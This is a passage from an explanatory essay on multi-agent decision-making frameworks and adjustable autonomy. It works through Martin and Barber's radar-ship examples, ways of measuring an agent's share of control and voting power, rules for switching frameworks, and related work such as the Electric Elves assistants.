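An agent can take part in many frameworks, so it can have several grades at once. For example, ship 2 might also have to avoid colliding with ship 3, maintain its radar and search an area of sea.

| Ship 2's goal | D | G | C | Ship 2's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce interference | ship 1 | ship 1's and ship 2's interference goals | ships 1 and 2 | command-driven |
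| Avoid collision | ships 2 and 3 | ship 2's and ship 3's collision goals | ships 2 and 3 | true consensus |
| Keep the radar in repair | ship 2 | ship 2's repair goal | ship 2 | locally autonomous |
| Search the area | ship 2 | ship 2's search goal | ships 2 and 3 | master |

Ship 2 has no overall grade here, because averaging its four positions on the line would require judging how much each goal matters. People disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous because they disagree on that same question. Two agents can also have different relationships for different goals. Ship 3 is in a true consensus with ship 2 about collisions but takes orders from it about the search.

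Chains of command work in the same way. Suppose ship 1 orders ship 2 to clear a band of frequencies, and ship 2 passes part of the job to ship 3. Ship 2 is command-driven for the original goal, but the subgoal it passes on can have its own framework, with ship 2 as master and ship 3 in C. The notation has no set for rank, so a reader needs both frameworks to see the three-rank hierarchy.

### Positions without a name

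The four names don't cover every position. An example with two agents, ship 1 and ship 2, and one goal that belongs to ship 1 shows this. D can be ship 1, ship 2 or both, and so can C, which gives nine frameworks. Applying Martin and Barber's conditions to each gives the following grades, assuming that joint decision-makers have equal power.

| Who decides (D) | Who must carry it out (C) | Ship 1, whose goal it is | Ship 2 |
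|---|---|---|---|
| ship 1 | ship 1 | locally autonomous | takes no part |
| ship 1 | ship 2 | master | command-driven |
| ship 1 | both | master | command-driven |
| ship 2 | ship 1 | command-driven | master |
| ship 2 | ship 2 | no name | no name |
| ship 2 | both | command-driven | master |
| both | ship 1 | no name | no name |
| both | ship 2 | no name | no name |
| both | both | true consensus | true consensus |

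Ship 1 has a name in six of the nine frameworks, and in the other three neither ship has one.

In two of these three, both ships decide but only one has to act. For example, they might work out together how to clear ship 1's radar, knowing that only ship 1 will change frequency. Neither ship is a master or locally autonomous, because there are two decision-makers, and neither is command-driven, because both are in D. Nor is this true consensus, which requires D and C to be the same set. Yet the arrangement is ordinary, as when two friends plan a trip that only one of them will take.

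In the remaining framework, ship 2 alone decides and acts on a goal that belongs to ship 1. For example, ship 2 might change its own frequency to clear the interference on ship 1's radar. Ship 2 isn't locally autonomous because the goal isn't its own, and it isn't a master because its decisions bind nobody else. Leaving ship 1 without a grade is reasonable, since the definition of autonomy covers only goals that an agent actively pursues, and ship 1 is leaving this one to ship 2. Leaving ship 2 without a grade is harder to justify, because it is pursuing the goal without any intervention and so should be at the top of the spectrum.

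Ship 2 could fall under a named grade by taking on its own goal with the same content, "ship 1's radar is clear". It would then be locally autonomous about that goal, but ship 1's version would need a separate framework or a NULL one. If both versions were in one framework, ship 2 would not be locally autonomous, because that grade requires G to have exactly one member. For the same reason, an agent that decides alone about two of its own goals together, and binds only itself, doesn't fall under a named grade either.

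Most of these gaps come from the formal conditions, which include requirements about C and about whose goal it is. Martin and Barber also describe the grades in words, without these requirements. An agent in true consensus "shares decision-making control equally" with the other decision-makers, as both ships do when they decide together and only one acts. A locally autonomous or master agent decides alone and may or may not give orders. This fits ship 2 when it clears ship 1's radar by itself. By these descriptions, the only participant in the table without a grade is ship 1 in that last case.

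With a third agent there is another gap, which is probably more important. Suppose ships 1 and 2 decide together and ship 3 must carry out their decisions, so D = {ship 1, ship 2} and C = {ship 1, ship 2, ship 3}. Ship 3 is command-driven under the 2006 article's definition, in which orders can come from one agent or several. In the 2002 slides, though, a command-driven agent "obeys Master", and this group has no master. Ships 1 and 2 aren't masters, since neither decides alone, and they aren't in true consensus, since C has a member that D lacks. The result is the same if ships 1 and 2 only give orders, so that C = {ship 3}.

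A committee with staff works this way, as do two managers who share an assistant, so one would expect the arrangement to come up. The agents could approximate it with named grades. Ships 1 and 2 could decide in true consensus and assign a subgoal to ship 1, which then acts as master over ship 3 for that subgoal. But ship 3 would then answer to ship 1 alone. If ship 1 passed on the order in a form that ship 2 had not agreed to, ship 2 would have no say under the second framework. The single framework with two decision-makers and three agents in C avoids this, and the notation can record it.

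The missing names don't make the notation incomplete, and Martin and Barber introduce the names mainly to make frameworks easier to discuss. But an agent also classifies its own position to find the matching procedures for making decisions and interacting with others. If a designer gives it procedures for only the four grades, it will have none to follow in an unnamed position. Designers who want committees with staff have to add a procedure for them, and might as well add a name. None of the five global DMFs that Martin and Barber chose for three agents puts an agent in an unnamed position, so the gap didn't affect their work.

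### What a framework leaves open

A framework with three equal decision-makers doesn't specify how they reach a decision. They can each suggest a solution and vote, or negotiate until all three agree. Martin and Barber deliberately left this out so the same notation would work with many procedures. Agents choose a procedure after establishing the framework, and the designer has to list which procedures suit which sets of decision-makers.

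The Austin group used more than one procedure for consensus. In the 2000 demonstration, each ship proposed a set of frequencies with an estimate of the interference it would cause, and the ships adopted the proposal with the lowest estimated interference. In the 2006 article, the ships voted on the proposals. Both procedures count as true consensus, and in both papers every agent plays "an equal part".

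But equal places in D don't guarantee equal influence. Under the 2000 procedure, each ship based its estimates on its own model of its surroundings. A ship with an overly optimistic model would tend to win, and knowing less about nearby radars might make a ship more optimistic. A vote reduces this problem, but the group then needs a rule for breaking ties, and a rule that always favours the same ship gives that ship more influence. The grade records who is entitled to take part, but who actually gets their way also depends on the procedure.

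Martin and Barber also mention several features that a later version of the notation might express, including veto power. Suppose ship 1 plans the frequencies and ship 2 can reject a plan but can't propose one. Listing only ship 1 in D omits ship 2's veto, while listing both wrongly shows ship 2 as having a full part in creating, choosing and assigning subgoals.

Supervision and "check-off" requirements raise the same problem. A human officer who must approve each frequency change before it takes effect is neither an ordinary decision-maker nor absent from the decision. The officer doesn't belong in C either, since nobody assigns the officer any work. The fuller version of the notation, which allows decision-makers to have different strengths, doesn't capture this role. Giving the officer more weight than the ship would still describe someone who helps make the plan, but this officer only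 judges the plan once it exists.

They also mention a requirement to exchange information while deciding. This would cover the convoy driver who ought to report a closed road, and consultation, where ship 1 must ask ship 2 for its position before choosing frequencies but still chooses alone. As the notation stands, a ship that must consult and a ship that never asks anyone have identical records, and both can be locally autonomous.

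## Putting a number on an agent's share of control

Barber and Martin's line from 0 to 1 has three marked points, but an agent could also fall between them. In the fuller version of their notation, the decision-makers for a goal can have different strengths, which Martin and Barber say allows for "supervisory and supervised" roles. For example, two ships might choose frequencies together, with one having more say. The supervised ship would then fall somewhere between command-driven and true consensus, and its supervisor somewhere between true consensus and master. Placing them exactly requires a number for each agent.

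### From four values to one

In an early paper from the Austin group, *Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems*, McKay and Barber (1998) describe an agent's grade of autonomy for each goal with four values: responsibility, commitment, independence and authority. They distinguish the named grades mainly by who owns the goal and who plans for it. A locally autonomous agent does both, while a command-driven agent owns its goal but has handed the planning to a master.

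Four values hold more information than one, but ranking agents by them requires deciding how much each value counts. If one agent has more independence than another but less authority, it isn't clear which is more autonomous. The later notation makes this easier by listing the agents who must carry out the decisions separately, in C, so the number on the line has to measure only an agent's part in making those decisions.

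Luck and colleagues summarise how Barber and Martin measured this in 1999. Between the two ends of the line, an agent in a consensus has autonomy "limited in proportion to the number of agents" who decide. Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, describe the measure in the Austin group's work from 2000 as an agent's relative decision strength in reaching a common goal. Neither summary prints a formula, but together they imply a simple one:

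agent's share = agent's strength ÷ total strength of all the agents in D

With n equal decision-makers, each has a share of 1/n. If ship 1 has strength 3 and ships 2 and 3 have strength 1 each, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The shares for a goal always add up to one, so no agent can gain control unless another loses some. Joining a consensus therefore looks like a pure sacrifice. Martin and Barber likewise describe their agents as able to decide everything for themselves but willing to "give up some or all" of that control to perform better.

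But agents also gain some control over each other's goals when they pool them. Suppose three ships each make decisions alone about their own radar, then start deciding about all three radars by consensus. Each ship's share of control over its own radar falls from 1 to 1/3, but it gains a 1/3 share in each of the other two, so its shares still add up to 1. The grade doesn't count this gain because Barber and Martin define autonomy only for goals the agent itself is pursuing.

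### Where consensus falls on the line

When ships decide together on equal terms, each has a share of 1/3 in a group of three and 1/8 in a group of eight. Both groups are in true consensus, but their shares are not in the middle of the line, where Barber and Martin drew that grade. Consensus gives each agent a share of one half only when there are two agents.

Shares also may not follow the order of the positions when groups differ in size. If two ships decide together with strengths 3 and 2, the junior ship is supervised but has a share of 0.4. An equal member of a group of three has a share of about 0.33. If one ship in a group of eight has strength 2 and the other seven have strength 1, it has more say than any other member, but its share is only 2/9, or about 0.22. So a supervisor can have a smaller share than an equal partner in another group, who can have a smaller share than a subordinate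 in a third.

One way to keep consensus in the middle is to compare each agent's strength with the average strength of the other decision-makers:

position = agent's strength ÷ (agent's strength + average strength of the others)

Whatever the size of the group, an equal member then gets one half, a supervisor gets more, and a supervised agent gets less. For example, agents with strengths 3, 1 and 1 have positions 0.75, 0.33 and 0.33. If we put an agent with no fellow decision-makers at 1, the ends of the line stay where they were.

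The comparison with the average gives the same number to a ship deciding with one partner and a ship deciding with seven. That fits Barber and Martin's definition of autonomy badly, since seven partners can intervene more than one can. The share therefore suits the definition better, although the comparison with the average suits the drawing. Barber and Martin's slides label the line a spectrum of "Decision-Making Interaction Styles", which is easier to read as a row of different arrangements than as a scale of amounts, so I wouldn't read a distance on it as a quantity of autonomy.

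### Share and influence

A larger share doesn't always bring more influence over the outcome. Suppose three ships vote on a frequency plan, with each vote weighted by the ship's strength, and the plan passes if it gets more than half of the total weight. With strengths 3, 1 and 1, ship 1 holds 60% of the weight and decides every vote alone. With strengths 2, 2 and 1, any two ships can pass a plan and no ship can pass one alone, so ship 3 has the same influence as each of the others even though its share is half as large.

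Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 separately proposed the standard measure of a voter's control, known as voting power. It is how often the voter's choice settles the result when every combination of the other voters' votes is treated as equally likely. If three ships have strengths 2, 2 and 1, ships 1 and 2 can vote in four ways: both yes, both no, or one of each in either order. Ship 3 settles the result in the two cases where they disagree, so its voting power is 50%. The same count gives 50% for ships 1 and 2.

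| Strengths | Shares | Voting power, majority rule | Voting power, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 2, 1, 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 75%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 25%, 25%, 25% |

Under unanimity the strengths make no difference, since any ship can block a plan.

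This is awkward for supervised positions. With two agents and majority voting, any difference in strength gives the stronger agent complete control, so strengths of 51 and 49 have the same effect as 99 and 1. With three agents, either one has more than half the weight and decides everything, or each has less than half and all three have equal influence. The only exception is when one agent has exactly half, as with strengths 2, 1 and 1. Ship 1 then needs one other ship to pass a plan, and the others can't pass anything without it. That gives ship 1 a veto and a supervisory role, but only if a tie counts as a defeat.

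An agent with strength 1, in a group where the other two have strengths 3 and 1, is therefore command-driven in practice, even though its share classes it as supervised. It may also spend time working out proposals and casting votes that can't change the decision. A designer who looked only at the shares would wrongly think that ships 2 and 3 contributed 40% of the group's judgement.

As a group grows, a ship's voting power falls by a smaller proportion than its share of control. When eight equal ships vote and a plan needs five votes, one ship settles the result if exactly four of the other seven vote yes, which happens in 35 of the 128 possible cases, or about 27%. Going from three ships to eight cuts a ship's share from 33% to 12.5%, but its chance of settling a vote only from 50% to 27%.

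A weakness of voting power is that it assumes the other ships vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Ships that get their information from the same source may nearly always agree. If ships 1 and 2 always vote together in the group with strengths 2, 2 and 1, ship 3's vote never decides the outcome, although its calculated voting power is 50%. The calculation also leaves out who writes the plans, and a ship that writes every plan can steer the group without a large vote.

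### When the share is a fair measure

If all decision-makers have equal strength and the procedure treats them alike, equal shares reflect equal influence. Both conditions held in the 2006 experiments. When strengths are unequal, an agent's share matches its influence exactly under some procedures.

The simplest way to turn shares of control into a group decision is a lottery. Each ship proposes a plan, and the group draws one at random, with each ship's chance equal to its share. A ship with a share of 0.2 then has its plan chosen one time in five on average.

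Averaging also works when the decision is a single quantity. Suppose the ships have to agree how long to switch their radars off for repairs. Ship 1, with strength 3, proposes 10 minutes, while ships 2 and 3, with strength 1 each, propose 20. The weighted average is 14 minutes. If ship 1 raises its proposal by 5 minutes, the average rises by 3, or 60% of that increase. But averaging doesn't work for frequencies. If one plan puts ship 1 on frequency 10 and ship 2 on frequency 20, and another plan swaps them, averaging the plans equally puts both ships on 15, where they interfere.

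To choose between whole plans, the group can average the ships' estimates of how much interference each plan would cause, weighted by strength, and pick the plan with the lowest average. Suppose ship 1 estimates 10 for plan A and 12 for plan B, while ships 2 and 3 both estimate 20 for A and 10 for B. With strengths 3, 1 and 1, A averages 14 and B averages 11.2, so the group picks B. Under majority voting, ship 1 would have imposed A with its three of the five votes. Averaging gives each of the two supervised ships some influence, but less than ship 1, which is presumably what a designer wants from unequal strengths. Ships could exaggerate their estimates to gain influence, but this matters less when they share a designer and a purpose.

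The difficulty arises because a framework does not specify the decision procedure, which matters more when agents have unequal strengths. An agent's control then depends on the procedure, so a framework with strengths of 3, 1 and 1 could describe a dictatorship, an equal partnership or something in between. A designer choosing procedures for such a framework would have to check that each one gives the supervised agents the influence their strengths suggest.

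### Measures with more than one ingredient

Brainov and Hexmoor (2001), as Luck and colleagues describe their proposal, measure an agent's autonomy separately with respect to its user, its environment and the other agents in its group. Autonomy from other agents, which concerns how free the agent is from their interference, comes closest to Barber and Martin's measure. Barber and Martin count the user as one more agent, so a human who helps to choose the frequencies takes a share like any other agent. Measuring autonomy from the user separately would show whether an agent has lost control to a person or to another program, which a share of 0.5 can't show.

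In Brainov and Hexmoor's approach, an agent's autonomy from its environment varies with how predictable the environment is. The Austin definition leaves the environment out, so a ship that decides alone has a share of 1 whether conditions are calm or chaotic.

Beernaert and colleagues combine independence with the complexity of the task:

autonomy = independence × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Independence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the initiative in a task comes from the system. C is the complexity of the task, which in the simplest case is the number of ways to carry it out, and λ is a benchmark to compare it with. If λ is 10, a fully independent ship choosing between two frequencies scores 0.18, while one choosing among thirty scores 0.95. In the Austin scheme each ship decides alone, so each has a share of 1.

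Unlike the share, this separates a simple automatic device from a system with real choices to make. But the score depends heavily on the benchmark. With λ at 100, the same two ships score 0.02 and 0.26. Beernaert and colleagues also expect standards of complexity to rise as technology improves, so the same machine doing the same task would become less autonomous over the years. An agent's share, by contrast, changes only when the decision-makers or their strengths change.

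## How agents change grades while they run

An agent's grade for a goal depends on its place in the framework that covers the goal, so an agent changes its grade by replacing the framework. In Martin and Barber's system, the agent does this by editing the record attached to that goal in its own list. It must then make decisions about the goal as the new framework specifies. The difficult parts are knowing when a change is worth making and getting every other agent involved to make the same change.

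### Noticing a change and estimating its effects

The situation includes the agents' state, goals and environment, which is nearly everything, so the designer selects the characteristics that matter. For the radar ships, these include whether messages get through and how far apart the ships are. A characteristic the designer leaves out can't prompt a change of framework. If a radar's power affects interference but isn't on the list, the ships won't distinguish a weak radar from a strong one when they choose a framework.

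In the 2000 demonstration by Barber and colleagues, a ship could sense the positions of other ships and how much interference its own radar had, but not where the interference came from. A command-driven ship could also tell its master that it still had interference after following an order, which happens when the master's model of the surroundings is wrong. This report shows that the last decision failed, but not whether a different set of decision-makers would have done better. To judge that, the agents need an estimate of how each possible decision-making framework would perform in the current situation.

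Martin and Barber suggest several ways to produce the estimates, including simple rules, records of past cases, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its choices bring. In their 2006 experiments, the agents looked up performance data that the researchers had recorded in advance. Martin and Barber don't recommend this method for deployed systems, and they report that a simple set of rules gave similar results in Martin's dissertation.

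### Choosing a framework

An agent then rates each framework it could move to:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

- **Benefit** is the expected performance of the new framework minus that of the current one, divided by the largest absolute value of expected performance. For radars, where less interference is better, it is the expected reduction in interference.
- **Cost** is a weighted sum of the penalties for breaking existing commitments and the resources the change uses up, such as bandwidth for messages. The designer sets the weights, and so decides how much cost matters relative to benefit.
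- **Feasibility** is 1 if the agent can communicate with every other agent in the new framework, and 0 if it can't.

The agent tries to move to the framework with the highest desirability, as long as that desirability is above zero. Otherwise it keeps its current framework.

In an example with invented numbers, three ships each choose their own radar frequency. Their expected interference is 60 if they continue this way, 42 if they decide by consensus, and 50 if one ship becomes master of the other two. The largest expected value is 90, and either change carries a penalty of 0.08.

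| Possible framework | Expected interference | Benefit | Benefit − cost | Desirability with communication | Desirability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 42 | (60 − 42) ÷ 90 = 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Master | 50 | (60 − 50) ÷ 90 = 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

If the ships can communicate, they try to move to consensus. The master arrangement would also be an improvement, but they don't try it first because the rule picks the best change. If they can't communicate, both options score 0 and the ships stay as they are.

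The rule has no term for how long a situation will last. Benefit is a rate, because performance is interference per unit of time, but the cost of switching occurs only once. A switch that lowers interference by 5 has a benefit of 0.06, so a cost of 0.08 rules it out even if the ships will stay in the same positions for a week. Conversely, the move to consensus scores 0.12 even if the situation is about to change again. A designer who knows how long situations usually last can adjust the weights to compensate.

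The cost term also leaves out the time that ships lose when they abandon a half-finished solution. Martin and Barber include this time in the interference they measure during a run, but the agent's calculation beforehand represents it only indirectly, through the commitment penalty.

Martin and Barber also say that an agent may need to estimate how likely the others are to agree. If feasibility in the formula were this probability, the formula would be slightly wrong, because it would multiply the message term by the probability even though the agent sends the messages whether or not the others agree. Suppose that messages account for 0.03 of the 0.08, and that there is a 10% chance of agreement on consensus. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012, so the agent makes the proposal. The expected gain is actually 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.05) − 0.03 = −0.015, so it should not have made the proposal. The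 problem doesn't arise when feasibility is 0 or 1, as in the experiments.

### Reaching agreement

An agent that wants to work alone can change its own record, but the members of a shared framework must all adopt the same record. McKay and Barber (1998) based their first procedure for this on the Contract Net Protocol, a 1980 scheme in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it and the announcer awards it. The Contract Net assumes that agents already know who announces and who bids. Their agents also had to settle who would be in charge, so they extended the protocol to cover agreements about grades. *A Communication Protocol Supporting Dynamic Autonomy Agreements in Multi-agent Systems* (Barber, Martin and McKay, 2001) sets out a later protocol, with the states a conversation can pass through and example message exchanges.

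As Martin and Barber summarise it, one agent acts as conversation manager and the negotiation has three phases:

1. Agents propose frameworks and make counter-proposals. A proposal gives D, G and C in full.
2. The agents accept or reject the proposals according to their own desirability ratings.
3. The agents receive confirmation that the attempt to set up the framework has succeeded or failed. If it has succeeded, each member attaches the framework to the relevant goals in its own list.

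Suppose ship 1 has an outdated estimate of how well consensus works and proposes itself as master. Ship 2 rates consensus higher and counter-proposes it. If ships 1 and 3 also rate consensus above zero, they can accept it, and ship 1 confirms the result. Because ship 2 can counter-propose, the group doesn't have to rely on ship 1's estimate.

Each ship in this example rates a framework by the whole group's performance, so the ships don't bargain over who gains most. They can disagree only when their information or costs differ. Agents with separate owners would have reasons to reject a framework that helps the group but harms them, so the second phase could fail often.

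Suppose the confirmation reaches ship 2 but not ship 3. Ships 1 and 2 believe that all three are in a consensus, while ship 3 doesn't know whether the negotiation succeeded. Asking for acknowledgements wouldn't remove this kind of doubt, because whichever ship sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. Martin and Barber therefore don't require certainty. The agents act as if they all share the same understanding, and if they turn out not to, they try to set up the same framework again or choose another.

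This approach is sensible, but an agent has to discover the mistake first. In the 2006 consensus procedure, each ship waits for a proposal from every member before it votes, so ships 1 and 2 would soon notice that ship 3 had sent nothing. Under a master, the mistake could last longer, because if ship 3 never learned that it had become command-driven, ship 1 might not find out until it sent an order.

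### Committing to a framework and leaving it

Agreeing to a framework doesn't guarantee that an agent will do its part, so Martin and Barber attach a penalty, a whole number from 0 to 4, to each agent's commitment. An agent incurs the penalty if it fails to take part as agreed, for example by refusing a task that the decision-makers assign, or if it dissolves the framework to set up a new one. In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a framework with one member and 2 for larger frameworks, so even an agent working alone had a small reason not to change frameworks.

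Higher penalties make frameworks more stable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weights turn each penalty point into a cost of 0.05. The cost of 0.08 in the earlier example is then 0.05 for giving up a one-member framework plus 0.03 for messages. Leaving a consensus has a cost of 0.10, not counting the message that announces it. If working alone gives an interference of 60, ships working alone will join a consensus only if they expect it to bring interference below 52.8. Ships already in a consensus will go back to working alone only if they expect interference under the consensus to exceed 69. Between these figures, ships keep their current arrangement. This prevents them from switching whenever the estimates change slightly, but two groups in identical situations can have different frameworks because of what happened earlier.

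Any member can dissolve a framework without the others' permission by telling them that it is no longer taking part. The framework then ends for everybody, but only the agent that dissolved it incurs the penalty. If ship 2 leaves a three-ship consensus, ships 1 and 3 have to work alone or negotiate again.

"Command-driven" has a weaker meaning than the name suggests. A command-driven agent must obey because it accepted the framework, and it can withdraw at any time if it judges that the benefit of leaving outweighs the penalty. Its master, whether a program or a human, cannot prevent this. The master can leave on the same terms, so the agent can't count on continuing to receive orders.

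Counting the dissolution of a group against only the agent that proposes it can also prevent useful changes. Suppose the three ships are in a consensus and expect that having a master would lower interference by 10, a benefit of 0.11. The ship that proposes the change subtracts 0.10 for dissolving the consensus and 0.03 for messages, so it rates the change at −0.02. If the other two ships subtract only the 0.03 for messages, they rate it at 0.08. Every ship would then accept the change if another ship proposed it, but none has a reason to propose it. The designer could avoid this by having every agent subtract the same amount for the same change, whoever proposes it.

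In the 2006 experiments, the penalty was only a number that each agent included in its own cost calculation, and agents never paid it. This works when one designer writes all the agents, because they can all be expected to include the penalty. An agent from another source could set its penalties to 0 and leave at any time. Among such agents, commitments would hold only if someone collected the penalty or if others could check a record of past behaviour before agreeing.

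### When communication fails

Martin and Barber let agents choose any framework they can set up in the new situation or keep the one they have, which is not checked for feasibility. A consensus formed while the radios worked therefore stays in place when they fail, even though its members can no longer exchange proposals or votes. Similarly, a command-driven ship stays command-driven when no order can reach it.

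A ship can always switch to local autonomy, since that involves no other agent, but whether it does depends on its estimates. Suppose the ships are in a consensus, communication fails, and they expect an interference of 60 if each works alone. If they expect 75 under the broken consensus, the benefit of leaving is 0.17 and the cost is 0.10, so they leave. If they expect 65, the benefit is only 0.06, so they stay in a consensus that can't decide anything.

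Staying can be reasonable, because the frequencies they last agreed on may still be good enough, and if the radios recover soon, the ships won't need a new agreement. But while they wait, no ship can change frequency in response to new interference without breaking its commitment.

A ship that does leave can't tell the others, because the radios are down, so only its own record changes. A master might then plan as if ship 2 were still using its assigned frequency when ship 2 has already chosen another. Once the link returns, the agents can make their records match again with the same procedure they use after a lost confirmation.

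### Planning transfers of control in advance

A broken radio is fairly easy to detect, but an agent that can receive messages and doesn't answer them causes a different problem. Humans often behave this way, so many researchers in adjustable autonomy, the wider field of changing how much an artificial agent decides for itself, study how and when an agent should hand a decision to a person.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system of this kind at the University of Southern California. Each researcher in the group had a software assistant, called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give presentations. One of Friday's hardest decisions was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday could, but asking too often was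 annoying, and the other attendees might be waiting for the answer.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask the user and when to decide by itself. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which wasted the other attendees' time. The developers then had Friday make the decision if the user didn't answer within five minutes, but this led to new failures. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because each postponement seemed reasonable by itself.

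Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer of control with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has control for up to five minutes, and then the agent decides. D is a change to the group's plans that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting. In the strategy ADH, the agent first tries to decide. If it can't in time, it changes the plans and then hands control to the human.

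An agent compares strategies by calculating the expected utility of each. The calculation uses how good each decider's decision is likely to be, how likely each is to respond by a given time, what the group loses by waiting, and what it loses and gains by changing plans. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a meeting is due to start now. A decision by the user is worth 10 and a decision by Friday is worth 4. Each minute of waiting subtracts 1, up to a total of 20. There is a 60% chance that the user answers within five minutes, in which case the average wait is two minutes. If not, there is a 50% chance that the user answers in the following ten minutes, with an average total wait of ten minutes. Otherwise the user never answers. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 2, and if this is done after five minutes of waiting, the next ten minutes subtract nothing.

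| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once (A) | 4 | 4.0 |
| Wait for the user (H) | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (10 − 10) + 0.2 × (0 − 20) | 0.8 |
| Wait five minutes, then Friday decides (H(5)A) | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (4 − 5) | 4.4 |
| Wait five minutes, postpone, wait ten more, then Friday decides (H(5)DH(10)A) | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (10 − 5 − 2) + 0.2 × (4 − 5 − 2) | 4.8 |

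Waiting for the user is much worse than never asking, but it becomes worthwhile once Friday can take control back. The longest strategy is best here because the penalty for postponing is small. If the penalty were 5 instead of 2, the last strategy would be worth 3.6 and H(5)A would be best.

The deployed version of Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. Scerri and colleagues report that Electric Elves ran for over six months and that Friday's choices were consistently sensible, though they were judging a system they used themselves. Some users also wanted to control when Friday asked them, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid or require certain actions.

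The planned sequence solves a problem that Martin and Barber's rule doesn't address. Suppose a human officer joins a ship's consensus and then goes to lunch. The radio still works, so feasibility is 1, and the situation hasn't changed unless the designer listed the officer's availability as one of its characteristics. The ship could wait indefinitely for the officer's vote, as the first Friday did, because a framework has no time limit and none of D, G and C can specify one. The rule also chooses only the next framework. Looking further ahead would let an agent see that a series of small changes can use more resources than one large change, as happened with the 50 postponements.

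In a transfer-of-control strategy, only one party controls a decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues leave aside strategies that ask several deciders at once, so two ships couldn't use a transfer-of-control strategy to settle a pair of frequencies together. The agent also transfers control without the recipient's agreement, and if it sends the request by email, it may not know whether the user has read it. Under the Austin protocol, by contrast, each member must accept a framework before it takes effect, and the framework also records who must carry out the decisions. Once agreed, a framework can cover any number of decisions about the goal, whereas Friday needs a strategy each time a decision comes up.

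The two methods could be combined fairly easily. A group could reach a consensus and also agree on a strategy for when a member stops answering, such as waiting for a fixed time and then working alone. Everybody would know in advance what a silent member was likely to do, which would also help after a radio failure.

### Conflicts between a human and an agent

A human who supervises a machine may take control without being asked. In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) give the example of an operator and an autopilot that steer an uncrewed aircraft in different directions at the same time. They criticise systems in which the agent switches among predefined levels, because these limit how the human and the agent can share a task. They also criticise systems in which nearly all contact starts with the agent asking for help. They point out that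 operators make mistakes, although most designs accept an operator's input without checking it.

They propose to detect conflicts over resources, which include energy, information, permissions and tasks. Each resource carries a record of who produced it and when, so the system can determine whether a conflict comes from the operator, the agent, the outside world or the rules both must follow, and then reallocate the resources. The paper presents only the concepts and a planned experiment with ground vehicles looking for fires, so there is no evidence yet that the method works.

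The Austin rule of one framework per goal would prevent the steering conflict if both parties followed the record. It wouldn't detect an operator who ignored the record and took the controls, or two authorised decisions about different goals that needed the same resource. Mercier and colleagues look for conflicts directly, so they could catch both, but their method requires a detailed model of the mission and its resources, which the (D, G, C) record doesn't.

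### Changing control through willingness to help

Frasheri (2020), in *Modelling and Control of the Collaborative Behavior of Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, lets the arrangement emerge from the choices of individual agents. Each agent has a willingness to interact, which covers both asking for help and giving it. This willingness depends on factors that represent the agent's state and interests. For example, a robot with a low battery might be more willing to ask for help with a search and less willing to help others. The agents' autonomy changes when they come to depend on one another.

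Frasheri tested the approach on agents that find and follow moving targets and on networks of mobile sensors that cover an area, and compared it with existing methods for each problem. The thesis also combines the approach with a central planner that assigns the overall mission. The agents handle local problems among themselves, so they ask the planner for a new plan less often.

With Martin and Barber's method, an agent needs an estimate for every framework it might choose, so designers have to list the possible frameworks in advance and keep the set small. An agent with a willingness to interact needs only to assess its own condition and respond to the requests it receives. It can also find new partners as it runs, which Martin and Barber's method doesn't cover.

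Willingness also reflects differences between agents, which the Austin experiments deliberately removed. If ship 3 is nearly out of fuel, the selection rule accounts for this only if the designer included fuel in the situation and supplied estimates for it. If ship 3's willingness fell with its fuel level, it could decline a request without any estimate of how the whole group would perform.

The drawback is that nobody compares the group's possible arrangements as a whole. Each agent may make a reasonable choice about helping its neighbours while the group would do much better with one master, and an agent that looks only at its own state cannot discover this. Willingness also describes a tendency to cooperate rather than an authority to decide, so an agent may be very willing to help without having agreed whose decision settles a disagreement. In the Austin system, the members settle that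 question before the work starts by accepting a framework.

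## The radar experiments and what they show

In their 2006 article, Martin and Barber used two sets of simulations to test their hypotheses that the best framework varies with the situation and that switching frameworks improves performance. In the first set, they measured how well five global frameworks worked in 72 situations. In the second, they kept changing the situation and compared ships that could switch frameworks with ships that couldn't.

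### The radar task

The ships' agents have to limit radar interference, which is energy from another source that a radar can't tell apart from echoes of its own signal. Interference makes targets harder to detect. In the 2000 demonstration paper, Barber and colleagues explain that the problem suits software because a person with a rule-based system may need hours or days to find good positions and frequencies for a group of ships, and conditions usually change much sooner.

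The simulator scores the interference one radar causes another from 0 to 100, on a straight-line scale that amounts to this formula:

interference = 100 × (1 − distance ÷ D − frequency difference ÷ F)

D is the distance at which two radars on the same frequency stop interfering, F is the frequency difference at which two radars in the same place stop interfering, and negative results count as 0. If D were 50 km and F were 40 MHz, a radar would receive an interference of 25 from another radar 25 km and 10 MHz away. Each radar's interference is the sum over all sources, and the agents try to minimise the total for the group.

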